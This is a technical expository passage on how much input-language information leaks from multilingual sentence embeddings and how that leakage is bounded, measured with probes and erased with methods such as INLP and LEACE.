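Zhao and colleagues start by assuming that a representation is nearly invariant, then ask how well a system can translate from it.

In the simplest case, an encoder g maps sentences from two source languages, L₀ and L₁, to vectors, and a decoder h turns those vectors into a target language L. The encoder is ε-universal, so the total variation distance between the two languages' distributions of vectors is at most ε. Write D₀ and D₁ for the distributions of correct target-language sentences in the two parallel collections, and Err for the probability that the system's output differs from the correct translation. Then, for any decoder,

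Err(L₀→L) + Err(L₁→L) ≥ d(D₀, D₁) − ε,

where d is total variation distance. The bound holds with unlimited data and computing power. Err is strict, since it counts any deviation from the single correct translation as an error, even a harmless synonym.

The proof follows three distributions through the system. First, decoding can't increase the distance between the two languages, so the distributions of outputs are at most ε apart. Second, the outputs for each source language can differ from the correct translations by no more than the error rate for that language. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, for example, the distribution of its outputs is at most 0.05 away from the correct one. Going from D₀ to the outputs for L₀, then to the outputs for L₁, and finally to D₁ therefore covers a distance of at most

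Err(L₀→L) + ε + Err(L₁→L).

The direct distance d(D₀, D₁) can't be longer than this route, and rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose the target is English and the sources are French and Swahili. In both collections, 70% of the English sentences come from the same distribution of news. The other 30% are parliamentary debates in the French collection and Bible verses in the Swahili one, so the total variation distance is 0.3. With a perfectly invariant encoder (ε = 0), the two error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one is 15% or more.

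The errors occur because the encoder has to put debates and verses on the same codes to make the two distributions match, although it can give each news sentence its own code. The decoder can output only one English sentence for each code. If it always chooses the debate, it translates French perfectly and gets 30% of the Swahili sentences wrong, which is the minimum total. This minimum falls to 20% with ε = 0.1 and to zero with ε = 0.3.

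Zhao and colleagues then extend the bound to translation among K languages, using a relaxed definition of invariance. The original definition would be too strict here, because the vector has to tell the decoder which language to produce. They therefore divide the space into one region for each target language, and require the source languages to be within ε of one another only inside each region. A vector may reveal the target language but not, beyond ε, the source. Write D_{i,k} for the distribution of correct sentences in language k when the source is language i. The worst error rate over all directions then satisfies

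max Err(L_i→L_k) ≥ ½ max d(D_{i,k}, D_{j,k}) − ε/2,

where the maximum on the right is over all targets k and pairs of different sources i and j. The average error satisfies

(1/K²) Σ_{i,k} Err(L_i→L_k) ≥ [1 / (K²(K − 1))] Σ_k Σ_{i<j} d(D_{i,k}, D_{j,k}) − ε/2.

If every distance is 0.3 and ε is 0, both the worst and the average error rate are at least 15%.

Zhao and colleagues call this an impossibility theorem, but the bound comes entirely from differences in subject matter. Two sets of English texts, one about parliament and one about the Bible, would also produce it. If the texts in the two input languages are translations of the same English sentences, d(D₀, D₁) is zero and the theorem allows perfect translation from a perfectly invariant code.

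They also describe a setting in which this happens. One shared distribution generates meanings, and each language has its own invertible function for turning a meaning into a sentence vector. The shared meaning is then a representation independent of the language and sufficient for translation. A system can learn to translate between languages never paired in its training data, as long as a chain of paired languages connects them, although the guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer. The setting relies on the strong assumption that each meaning has exactly one expression in every language, which Spanish violates with its two ways of saying "you".

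The theorem also assumes that the decoder receives only the invariant code. Most real translation systems don't meet this assumption, because their decoders attend to a separate vector for each input token, and those vectors need not be independent of the source language. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar way to avoid the bound, by giving the decoder the input sentence as well as the code. SONAR's decoder receives only a single vector, so this exception doesn't apply to it. But its vectors separate English from Spanish so clearly that ε is probably close to 1 for that pair. Since total variation distance can't exceed 1, the theorem then places almost no limit on how well SONAR can translate.

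## How is the leakage measured and bounded?

A successful probe gives a lower bound on the leakage, because the vectors contain at least as much information about the language as the probe extracts. An upper bound must hold for every possible classifier, including ones nobody has trained, so it has to come from a property of the encoder.

### Lower bounds from a probe's probabilities

The lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues is the entropy H(L) minus the probe's cross-entropy H_q(L | Z). To derive it, write q(l | z) for the probability that the probe gives to language l on receiving the vector z, and p(l | z) for the true probability. The cross-entropy then has two parts:

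H_q(L | Z) = H(L | Z) + average of KL( p(· | z) ‖ q(· | z) ).

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(L | Z). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(L) therefore can't overstate the leakage.

If two languages are equally common and the probe always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so at least about 0.85 of the 1 bit of language information leaks. The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out sentences, since a flexible probe can memorise its training labels.

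An overconfident probe gives a poor bound. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time but always gives its guess a probability of 0.999999. Each mistake then has a loss of about 20 bits, so the cross-entropy is 0.997 bits and the bound is almost zero. If the probe gave the same guesses a probability of 0.95 instead, the bound would be 0.71 bits. Researchers can fix this by rescaling the probabilities on a separate set of sentences.

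Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, point out that cross-entropy can be low either because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. Two layers with different lower bounds could therefore still contain the same amount of information about the language.

### From accuracy to bits

Most papers report accuracy rather than cross-entropy. Fano's inequality converts an error rate e on K languages into bits:

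I(L; Z) ≥ H(L) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The probe computes its guess from z, so by the data-processing inequality the guess can't contain more information about the language than z does. Someone who sees only the guess is still uncertain about whether it is wrong, which is worth at most h(e) bits. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, the true language is one of the other K − 1, which adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

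For 11 equally common languages, H(L) is 3.46 bits. At 99.7% accuracy, the two subtracted terms are 0.029 and 0.010 bits, so at least 3.42 of the 3.46 bits leak.

The table applies the same formula to the toy example of 80% accuracy on two languages, two results from Kim and Lee, the captions in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, and a hypothetical probe for 200 languages.

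| Case | Languages | Accuracy | H(L), bits | Minimum leakage, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy example | 2 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | 5 | 99.8% | 2.32 | 2.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, last layer | 5 | 88.4% | 2.32 | 1.57 |
| SigLIP-2, caption embeddings | 13 | 99.7% | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Hypothetical | 200 | 71% | 7.64 | 4.56 |

The probe with 71% accuracy establishes more bits of leakage than a perfect probe on 13 languages could. The formula uses accuracy, so it doesn't apply to LaBSE's F1 score of 71 on FLORES-200, but the leakage there is probably similar.

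Fano's inequality assumes the worst case, in which a wrong guess leaves all the other languages equally likely. If a probe confuses only Danish and Norwegian, the vectors contain more information than the inequality gives. Computing the mutual information between true and guessed languages from the full confusion matrix recovers some of the difference.

For two languages, accuracy also gives a lower bound on total variation distance. Let E be the set of vectors that the probe labels English. If the languages are equally common, its accuracy is

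½ P(E) + ½ (1 − Q(E)) = ½ + ½ (P(E) − Q(E)) ≤ ½ + ½ d(P, Q),

so the distance d(P, Q) is at least twice the accuracy minus one. With 99% accuracy it is at least 0.98, and the encoder can't be ε-universal in Zhao and colleagues' sense for any ε below 0.98. The best possible classifier turns the inequality into an equality, as Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) explain in *FARE*, a paper on hiding attributes such as race or gender from classifiers. If one language is more common, the same formula holds for the average of the two languages' accuracies.

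### Sampling error

These bounds depend on the probe's true accuracy, which researchers estimate from a limited test set. Suppose a probe is tested on 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 11 languages and makes 33 errors on the 11,000 items, for an accuracy of 99.7%. If the errors are independent, the true error rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, and at least 3.41 bits leak. But errors may cluster in a few odd sentences, such as lists of numbers that look much the same in every language. In the extreme case, all 33 errors come from three sentences that fail in every language, so the evidence amounts to three failures in 1,000. The true error rate could then be as high as 0.8%, which lowers the bound to 3.37 bits.

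A bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole sentences. It draws 1,000 sentences at random with replacement, keeps all 11 versions of each, and recomputes the accuracy. Repeating this many times shows how much the accuracy varies.

Grouping makes little difference to a strong result like this one, but it can matter near chance, where it sometimes narrows the uncertainty. For example, a two-language probe that responds only to content gives a sentence and its translation the same label, so it gets one of the two right and scores exactly 50% on any parallel test set. Treating 2,000 such items as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, even though the score does not vary.

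Kim and Lee tested the difference between their linear and MLP probes with paired t-tests across layers. A model's layers all process the same sentences, so the layers aren't independent samples, and the tests are weak evidence that the difference would hold on new sentences. Kim and Lee also scored the probes on their validation set. If they used that set to choose training settings too, the accuracies will be slightly too high.

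### When a probe fails

A probe at chance gives a lower bound of zero on the leakage, which holds for every representation. The actual leakage could be much higher. Suppose a vector has two independent coordinates, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the language is English when the product ab is positive and Spanish when it is negative. Either coordinate alone gives no information about the language, but their product always identifies it, so the full 1 bit leaks.

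A linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing here. Both languages have an average vector of (0, 0), so any weighted sum of a and b has the same average in English as in Spanish. The logistic loss is convex in this sum, which means that variation around the average can only increase the loss. The best the probe can do is give both languages a probability of 0.5 every time, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit. (Somebody could draw a line by hand that separates one of the four points from the rest and be right 75% of the time, but minimising cross-entropy doesn't lead there.)

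Lee and Kondor (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, with the two signs embedded at random in 64 dimensions. The linear probe scored 50.1%, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, scored 100%.

More sophisticated estimators can fail in the same way. One popular method trains a network T, called a critic, to make the right-hand side of

I(X; Z) ≥ E[T(x, z)] − ln E[exp T(x′, z)]

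as large as possible, where x and z belong together and x′ is an unrelated input. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, give a simple counterexample to reading a low value as safety. Let X take 256 equally likely values and let Z be an exact copy of X, so that 8 bits leak. A critic that always outputs zero gives an estimate of 0 − ln 1 = 0.

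They also reviewed several attempts to hide text from a server that runs part of a language model. In one set of experiments, only four of the 24 required probes passed their calibration checks, so low scores from the other 20 were not evidence that the text was safe. In another study, an indexing error had paired each token's vector with the next token's label. The resulting scores measured how well the vectors predicted the next token and were not reliable evidence of whether an attacker could recover the current one.

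When a probe fails to recover the input language, researchers need a positive control. They can add a known language signal to the vectors and check that the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, detects it. Detecting the signal rules out a broken probe, but the original failure still doesn't set an upper bound on the leakage.

### Usable information

The product of signs leaks a full bit by one standard and nothing by another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the second standard precise by fixing a family V of classifiers in advance. The conditional entropy is then the best cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve,

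H_V(L | Z) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(l | z),

and H_V(L) is the best cross-entropy without seeing z. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → L) = H_V(L) − H_V(L | Z).

Usable information is the number of bits about the language that the family V could extract with unlimited training data. If V contains all functions, it equals ordinary mutual information. For the product of signs, it is 0 bits with only linear probes and 1 bit with quadratic probes. V must include the option of ignoring z, so usable information is never negative.

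Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. Language models can also make information more usable as they process it, which may be why nearest-neighbour scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B were higher in the last layer than in the middle. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the concept to compare what different models can extract from a representation.

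Fixing the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples is within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true usable information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). R measures how flexible the family is and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B limits how large the logarithm of any predicted probability can be.

This gives an upper bound as well as a lower one, but the upper bound is loose and applies only to what the family can extract. If B = 5, the probe never gives a language a probability below 0.7%. With 10,000 sentences and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.39 bits. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 15 million sentences.

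### Description length

Two representations can contain the same usable information even if a probe needs far more training data to extract it from one than from the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because it gives the correct label l a high probability given the vector z, and Alice can encode that label in −log₂ q(l | z) bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also needs enough bits for him to reconstruct it.

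With the online code, Alice and Bob agree on a training procedure and split the data into blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where qᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

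Suppose there are 1,000 sentences in two languages, split into blocks of 10, 90 and 900. The first 10 labels take one bit each. With one representation, the probe then needs 0.2 bits per label for the next 90 and 0.05 for the last 900, for a total of 10 + 18 + 45 = 73 bits. With another, it needs 0.9 and then 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 10 + 81 + 450 = 541 bits. Even if probes trained on all 1,000 sentences were equally accurate, the first representation makes the language label much easier to learn.

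The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the probe. Alice sends a distribution β over the probe's weights, which takes KL(β ‖ α) bits relative to a distribution α agreed in advance, and then sends the labels encoded with that probe. A simple rule leaves many weights close to α, so it takes few bits to send. Voita and Titov found that the two codes led to the same conclusions, and the online code is easier to implement because it uses an ordinary probe.

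They tested both on parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, using the random-label control tasks. At the lowest layer, the probe was less accurate on the real task (93.7%) than on the control (96.3%). Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's vectors would seem to mark parts of speech no better than arbitrary labels. The online code needed 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the control labels. One layer up, it needed 96 and 515 kilobits. Researchers still use this method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

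On average, the saving per label compared with the trivial code of length H(L) can't exceed I(L; Z). Description length therefore also gives a lower bound on leakage, but usually a weaker one than a fully trained probe gives, because it includes the extra code length needed to learn the probe.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, ask how much an observer can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. The observer starts with prior beliefs about how languages and vectors are related, and updates them on data d_N, which contains N examples. Bayesian mutual information is

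I_θ(Z → L | d_N) = H_θ(L | d_N) − H_θ(L | Z, d_N).

Both terms are cross-entropies that score the observer's predictions on the true distribution, first without z and then with it. The result is a curve over N that starts at zero if the observer's initial predictions don't depend on z. With more data, the curve approaches the usable information for the observer's family of classifiers, or the full mutual information if that family includes the true distribution of the language given z.

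Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose z is a coin flip unrelated to the language, but the observer believes that heads makes English twice as likely as Spanish and that tails makes Spanish twice as likely as English. Without z, the observer's cross-entropy is 1 bit. With z, it is ½ log₂ 1.5 + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell found a similar effect in experiments on parts of speech and grammatical dependencies. With very few examples, high-dimensional vectors such as BERT's made predictions worse because the observer overfitted. For a rare language with 50 labelled sentences, the measured value can therefore be low or negative even if leakage is strong.

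### Which probes to try

Advice to use a stronger probe is vague because a probe can be strengthened in many ways. Lee and Kondor derive an ordering of probes from the partial arbitrariness of a representation's coordinates. They prove, under mild conditions, that if two models always give the same outputs, an invertible linear map plus a shift turns one model's final-layer vectors into the other's. A family of probes should therefore work equally well before and after such a change of coordinates.

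They also keep the family simple by requiring it to be a finite-dimensional space of continuous scoring functions. The only nonzero families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 0 is a constant guess, degree 1 is a linear probe, degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, and so on. Degree 2 is enough to easily detect the product of signs, which a linear probe misses entirely.

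No probe of finite degree is enough to give an upper bound on the leakage. For every N from 2 to 8, Lee and Kondor built tasks that probes of degree N − 1 can't solve at all, while probes of degree N score at least 98.5%. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with degree. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe has 1,025 coefficients per language, but a full quadratic probe has 525,825.

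With limited data, a larger family of probes can also score worse. Lee and Kondor combined the scores of simpler probes for Pythia-410m, a small language model, on a task about whether subjects and verbs agree. A linear combination scored 0.755, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A full quadratic scored 0.872, and a restricted quadratic with far fewer coefficients scored 0.955. The full quadratic could have represented the restricted one, so its lower score was due to overfitting. Similarly, in "Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?", a small neural network and a linear support vector machine scored 96–98%, slightly below ordinary logistic regression.

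The symmetry argument is strongest at the final layer, where Lee and Kondor prove it. They acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries, so polynomial degree is a sensible convention there rather than the only correct choice.

### From a cap on information to a cap on accuracy

If somebody has established that the mutual information is small, this limits every classifier at once. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the real pairs (L, Z) and pairs in which the language and vector are drawn independently. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. When two languages are equally common and the vector is independent of the language, any rule is right exactly half the time. A classifier's accuracy on real pairs can exceed this by at most the total variation distance, so

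accuracy ≤ ½ + √(I(L; Z) / 2).

For 0.01 bits (0.00693 nats), the square root term in the bound is 0.059, so no classifier can score above about 55.9%. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) proves a general version of this bound that covers any guess about any secret, even by an observer with unlimited computing power.

Pinsker's inequality gives a nearly exact bound on accuracy for small leaks but a loose one for large leaks. At 0.5 bits, its upper bound is 91.6%, compared with 89.0% from Fano's inequality, and at 1 bit it is 109%. Fano's bound is also tighter when there are more languages. For 11 equally common languages and a leak of 0.01 bits, Pinsker's bound is 15.0% and Fano's is 12.7%.

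Establishing the 0.01 bits is the hard part. Xiao and Devadas point out that there is no useful general upper bound on leakage for a deterministic function, even one with bounded outputs, because it may give every input a different output. Language models seem to do this, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved it for decoder-only models. A real upper bound therefore needs either a different kind of encoder or added noise.

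### A small set of codes

Jovanović and colleagues restrict the encoder to a finite set of outputs by using a decision tree that sorts inputs into k cells and gives every input in a cell the same vector. They can then count how often each group lands in each cell, put confidence intervals around the counts, and calculate the best accuracy any classifier could achieve.

Suppose an encoder has two codes, and it assigns the first to 51% of 10,000 English sentences and 49% of 10,000 unrelated Spanish sentences. The estimated total variation distance between the two languages' code distributions is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to about 0.034. So, with 95% confidence, no classifier of any kind can identify the language from the code with more than 51.7% accuracy.

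Jovanović and colleagues argue that a practical certificate must hold with high probability for the actual finite sample, make no assumptions about the data distribution or the classifier, and give a bound below the trivial maximum on real data. Nearly every ordinary sentence embedding in a sample occurs only once, so counting can't show how often the two languages share a vector. If each sentence were instead represented by one of a thousand codes, the code could carry at most about 10 bits, far too few to represent the meaning of arbitrary sentences.

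### Adding noise

Adding noise makes it possible to guarantee a bound on the leakage from richer vectors. This idea comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals by making it hard to tell whether a dataset includes them. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) describe the guarantee in terms of a test between two possibilities. Here, the two possibilities are that a vector came from a sentence or from its translation.

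Suppose an encoder places every sentence within 0.4 of its translation, and then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. Give an observer every advantage: they know the meaning, and they know the exact noise-free vectors u (English) and v (Spanish). They only have to decide which one produced the noisy vector. Noise at right angles to the line from u to v doesn't help, so they should look only at the position along that line and guess whichever vector is closer. They make a mistake when noise moves the vector by more than half the gap in the wrong direction. For a gap Δ and noise σ, their accuracy is

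Φ(Δ / 2σ) = Φ(0.4 / 2) = Φ(0.2) ≈ 57.9%.

This matches the formula in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) when both kinds of error are equally common.

The distances come from the 1,024-dimensional worked example, where unrelated sentences are about 45 apart. The same formula gives Φ(22.5) for these sentences, indistinguishable from 100%. Retrieval would therefore still work almost perfectly, while the probe's accuracy would fall from 99.997% to 57.9%.

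Xiao and Devadas bound the leakage in bits for Gaussian noise. When only one direction matters, the bound is ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²), where s² is the variance of the noise-free vectors and σ² is the variance of the noise. Once the meaning is known, the noise-free vector is 0.2 on either side of the midpoint, so s² is 0.04 and at most 0.028 bits leak. By Pinsker's inequality, the observer's accuracy is then at most 59.9%. This bound is slightly looser than the direct calculation because mutual information also includes differences in confidence that don't change the observer's guess.

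For a gap of 10, the formula gives a bound of 2.35 bits, although the leakage can't exceed 1 bit with two languages. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) proves that this bound is always too high when the noise-free outputs aren't Gaussian. If the noise distribution and the noise-free vectors are known, one can instead compute the probability of each language exactly, then average the remaining entropy to estimate the leakage directly. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes this approach to secrets in generated text, and describes it as stronger evidence than an attack, which can only give a lower bound on leakage.

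The 57.9% cap applies only to what the vector reveals beyond the meaning, not to clues from the subject matter. It also holds only for a single noisy copy. An observer with 100 copies of the same sentence, each with fresh noise, could average them to reduce the noise to 0.1 and be right Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% of the time.

### What noise costs in real embeddings

The guarantee of 57.9% needs noise 2.5 times as large as the gap between translations, which is far more than real embeddings can tolerate. According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely affects how well embeddings work in other tasks. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) cites results for GTR, a text retrieval encoder, whose retrieval score stayed around 0.3 with noise of 0.01 but dropped to about zero with noise of 0.1. Noise of 0.01 would give the 57.9% guarantee only if translations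 were at most 0.004 apart.

Translations are much further apart than that in LaBSE's last layer. Their average cosine similarity is 0.75, which is a distance of about 0.71 if the vectors have length 1. The guarantee would require noise of about 1.8 per coordinate, roughly 18 times the level that destroyed retrieval in GTR. With noise of 0.01, an informed observer could reach practically 100% accuracy.

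Adding noise only in the directions where translations differ could distort the representations less. In the worked example, translations differ only in the last coordinate, so noise there would give the same guarantee and leave the other 1,023 coordinates untouched. But real translations differ in many directions. In the variant where they also differ at random in each of the other coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they are about 3.2 apart. With noise of 1 in all coordinates, an observer who knows which vectors to expect could then identify the language with about 95% accuracy. An ordinary linear probe would still score 57.9%, because it can't use the extra differences without that knowledge.

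### Why every pair has to be close

The gap in the formula is the largest distance between any sentence and its translation, because a small average doesn't protect every pair. If 99% of pairs were 0.3 apart and 1% were 10 apart, the average would be about 0.4, but an informed observer could identify the language of sentences in the distant 1% with near certainty, since Φ(5) is above 99.9999%. Dong and colleagues' definition also requires the guarantee to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

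New sentence pairs may be farther apart than any pair in the test set. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen pairs is more than 0.4 apart, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of pairs are. This caps an informed observer's average accuracy at about 58.0% on similar text, but the cap doesn't apply to each individual sentence.

Differential privacy usually enforces its limit by clipping, which shrinks any vector above a maximum length. Clipping every embedding to a maximum length of 0.2 would keep translations within 0.4 of each other, but it would also keep unrelated sentences that close, so the noise would hide the meaning as well as the language. A useful guarantee needs a limit that applies only to translations, and proving such a limit for a neural encoder would require a proof that covers every sentence the encoder could receive.

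### What a leakage report should contain

Politis and Pappas recommend recording, for each claim, exactly what the observer sees, the target, the baseline guess and the independent unit for resampling. Bayazit and colleagues conclude from their comparison of latent-language methods that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim." For a language probe, a complete report could look like this, using the 11-language example:

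| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Representation | Average of the token vectors, last layer |
| Probe family | Linear and quadratic, with a positive control for each |
| Chance level | 9.1% (11 equally common languages) |
| Accuracy and bits | 99.7%, so at least 3.42 of 3.46 bits |
| Uncertainty | At least 3.37 bits with 95% confidence, allowing for errors clustered by sentence |
| Split | 1,000 test sentences, with all translations on the same side |
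| Guarantee | None |

"None" will be the right entry for almost any ordinary encoder. Including it matters most when the probe scores near chance, because readers may otherwise mistake the low score for a guarantee. If a method does offer a guarantee, the entry should specify which observers it covers. Linear erasure, for example, protects only against linear classifiers, while the noise bound covers any observer who sees a single noisy copy.

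## Can the language signal be erased?

A simple edit to the representations can stop every linear classifier from recovering the input language, but this is guaranteed only for the data and languages used to fit the edit. Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the language. Methods that also target nonlinear classifiers have to remove more information and usually lose some of the meaning.

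### Subtracting each language's mean

The simplest method subtracts a language's average vector from every vector in that language. In the worked example with 1,024 numbers per sentence, this erases the language completely, because English and Spanish differ only by a constant gap in the last number. Without that gap, a sentence and its translation have identical vectors. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* reported that the same edit made the language harder to identify on mBERT.

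Subtracting each language's average representation and adding back the overall average gives all languages the same average. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no smaller change does this. The edit requires knowing the language of every text.

But subtracting averages can also increase the leakage. Suppose the encoder records only the topic, with football as 1 and cooking as −1, in the collection where 80% of the English texts and 20% of the Spanish texts are about football and the rest are about cooking. The English average is 0.6 and the Spanish average is −0.6. Subtraction moves English football to 0.4 and Spanish football to 1.6, while English cooking moves to −1.6 and Spanish cooking to −0.4. Each of these four values occurs in only one language. The information the vectors carry about the language therefore rises from 0.28 bits to the full 1 bit, because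 the amount subtracted depends on the language. Averages computed from parallel sentences avoid this problem, since their content is the same in every language.

### Removing a language subspace

An edit that treats every vector by the same rule doesn't need the label. The averages of K languages differ along at most K − 1 directions, and a projection removes each vector's component in those directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the language subspace, the edit is

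z′ = z − UUᵀz.

Afterwards, all the languages have the same average on the data used to compute U. Any meaning that lies along the removed directions disappears too. In the worked example, the last number becomes 0 for every sentence, which removes the small variation due to meaning along with the gap between the languages.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses probes to find the directions to remove. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats on what remains until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

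One round of INLP is rarely enough, because the direction a classifier uses is generally not the direction in which the averages differ. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the English and Spanish averages differ by 4 in both. Within each language, the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier relies more on the less noisy number, with weights of (1, 4), and is right 98.7% of the time. After INLP removes that direction, the averages still differ along the remaining direction, (4, −1), and a new classifier is right 77% of the time. Removing the direction between the averages, (1, 1), would have reduced every linear classifier to 50% in one step.

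*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) made this comparison on gender in real word vectors. A single projection along the difference between the averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, used INLP to remove language identity. They ran 20 rounds on mBERT's token vectors from 15 languages, then clustered the vectors and measured how closely the clusters matched the languages. At the last layer, the match fell from 80.5% to 11.4%. When they edited both the vectors of English tokens and the model's output vectors, the share of English words among the model's top 50 predictions fell from 77% to 33%. For "mother", new predictions included the Greek "μητερα" and the Russian "мать". The predictions stayed about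 as close in meaning to the original word as before, which suggests that the edit did more than add noise.

The clustering result is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, because a probe can succeed on vectors that show no visible clusters.

### LEACE

Language is linearly erased when no linear classifier can predict it with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, where the loss is convex, such as cross-entropy. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if every language has the same average vector.

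If the average vector is the same for every language, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss at the average score is never greater than the average of the losses, so replacing every vector with the average for its language never increases the classifier's loss. When those averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same vector every time and can only make a constant guess.

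To see why they are necessary, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small change in the weights would lower the cross-entropy. For a language with share pᵢ and average μᵢ, the slope of the loss with respect to that language's weights is

pᵢ (μ − μᵢ),

where μ is the overall average. If μᵢ differs from μ, the slope isn't zero, so some small change in the weights improves on the constant guess.

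Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, among edits that multiply each vector by a fixed matrix and add a constant:

r(z) = z − W⁺ Π W (z − μ).

The formula works from right to left. It subtracts μ, then applies a whitening matrix W, which makes the vectors vary equally in all directions. Π keeps only the part of the whitened vector in directions that correlate with the language labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. With K languages, LEACE removes at most K − 1 dimensions.

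An example adapted from Belrose and colleagues shows how whitening lets LEACE erase the language with a smaller edit. Let the first number in a vector be c, which records the content and is either 1 or −1. Let the second be c + l, where l is 1 for English and −1 for Spanish, independently of the content. Only the second number correlates with the language. An ordinary projection erases the language by setting the second number to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE erases it by replacing the second number with c, which is available from the first, for an average squared change of only 1.

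In general, an ordinary projection discards everything in the removed directions, including the part that the remaining directions could predict. Whitening makes the directions uncorrelated, so the directions that LEACE keeps contain no linear information about the ones it removes. Belrose and colleagues prove that the resulting edit is the smallest for every distance measure based on an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance.

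To learn what information a model uses, it's important to erase that information while changing the representations as little as possible. In a test on parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasing parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with a similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between directions. Using only the second method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

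The theorem is about loss, so it doesn't strictly limit accuracy. Suppose 90% of the English vectors score 1 and the rest score −9, and the signs are reversed for Spanish. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing. But a threshold set at 0 by hand would classify 90% of the vectors correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random vector from one group scores higher than a random vector from the other. The AUROC in this example is 81%, where chance is 50%.

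### Frozen and retrained probes

To check an erasure method, researchers can reuse the old probe or train a new one. A frozen probe, trained before the edit, can fail even when the vectors still contain the language information. For example, multiplying every vector by −1 would make an accurate two-language probe with its threshold at zero get nearly every answer wrong, although the vectors would contain the same information as before. A retrained probe would learn the opposite weights. Similarly, if two directions both reveal the language and the old probe relies on one of them, removing that direction breaks the old probe, but a new probe can use the other direction.

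Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both kinds of probe on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated language subspaces from 7,500 English competition problems in MATH and their machine translations into ten other languages. They then tested the edits on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems professionally translated into the same 11 languages. The vectors came from the last token of each prompt.

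They built the subspaces in four ways:

- MEAN-SVD uses the directions in which the languages' average vectors differ.
- DIFFPCA subtracts the average over a problem's translations from each translation's vector, rescales the differences to equal length, and finds the directions in which they vary most.
- A first control takes the highest-variance directions without using language labels.
- A second control uses random directions.

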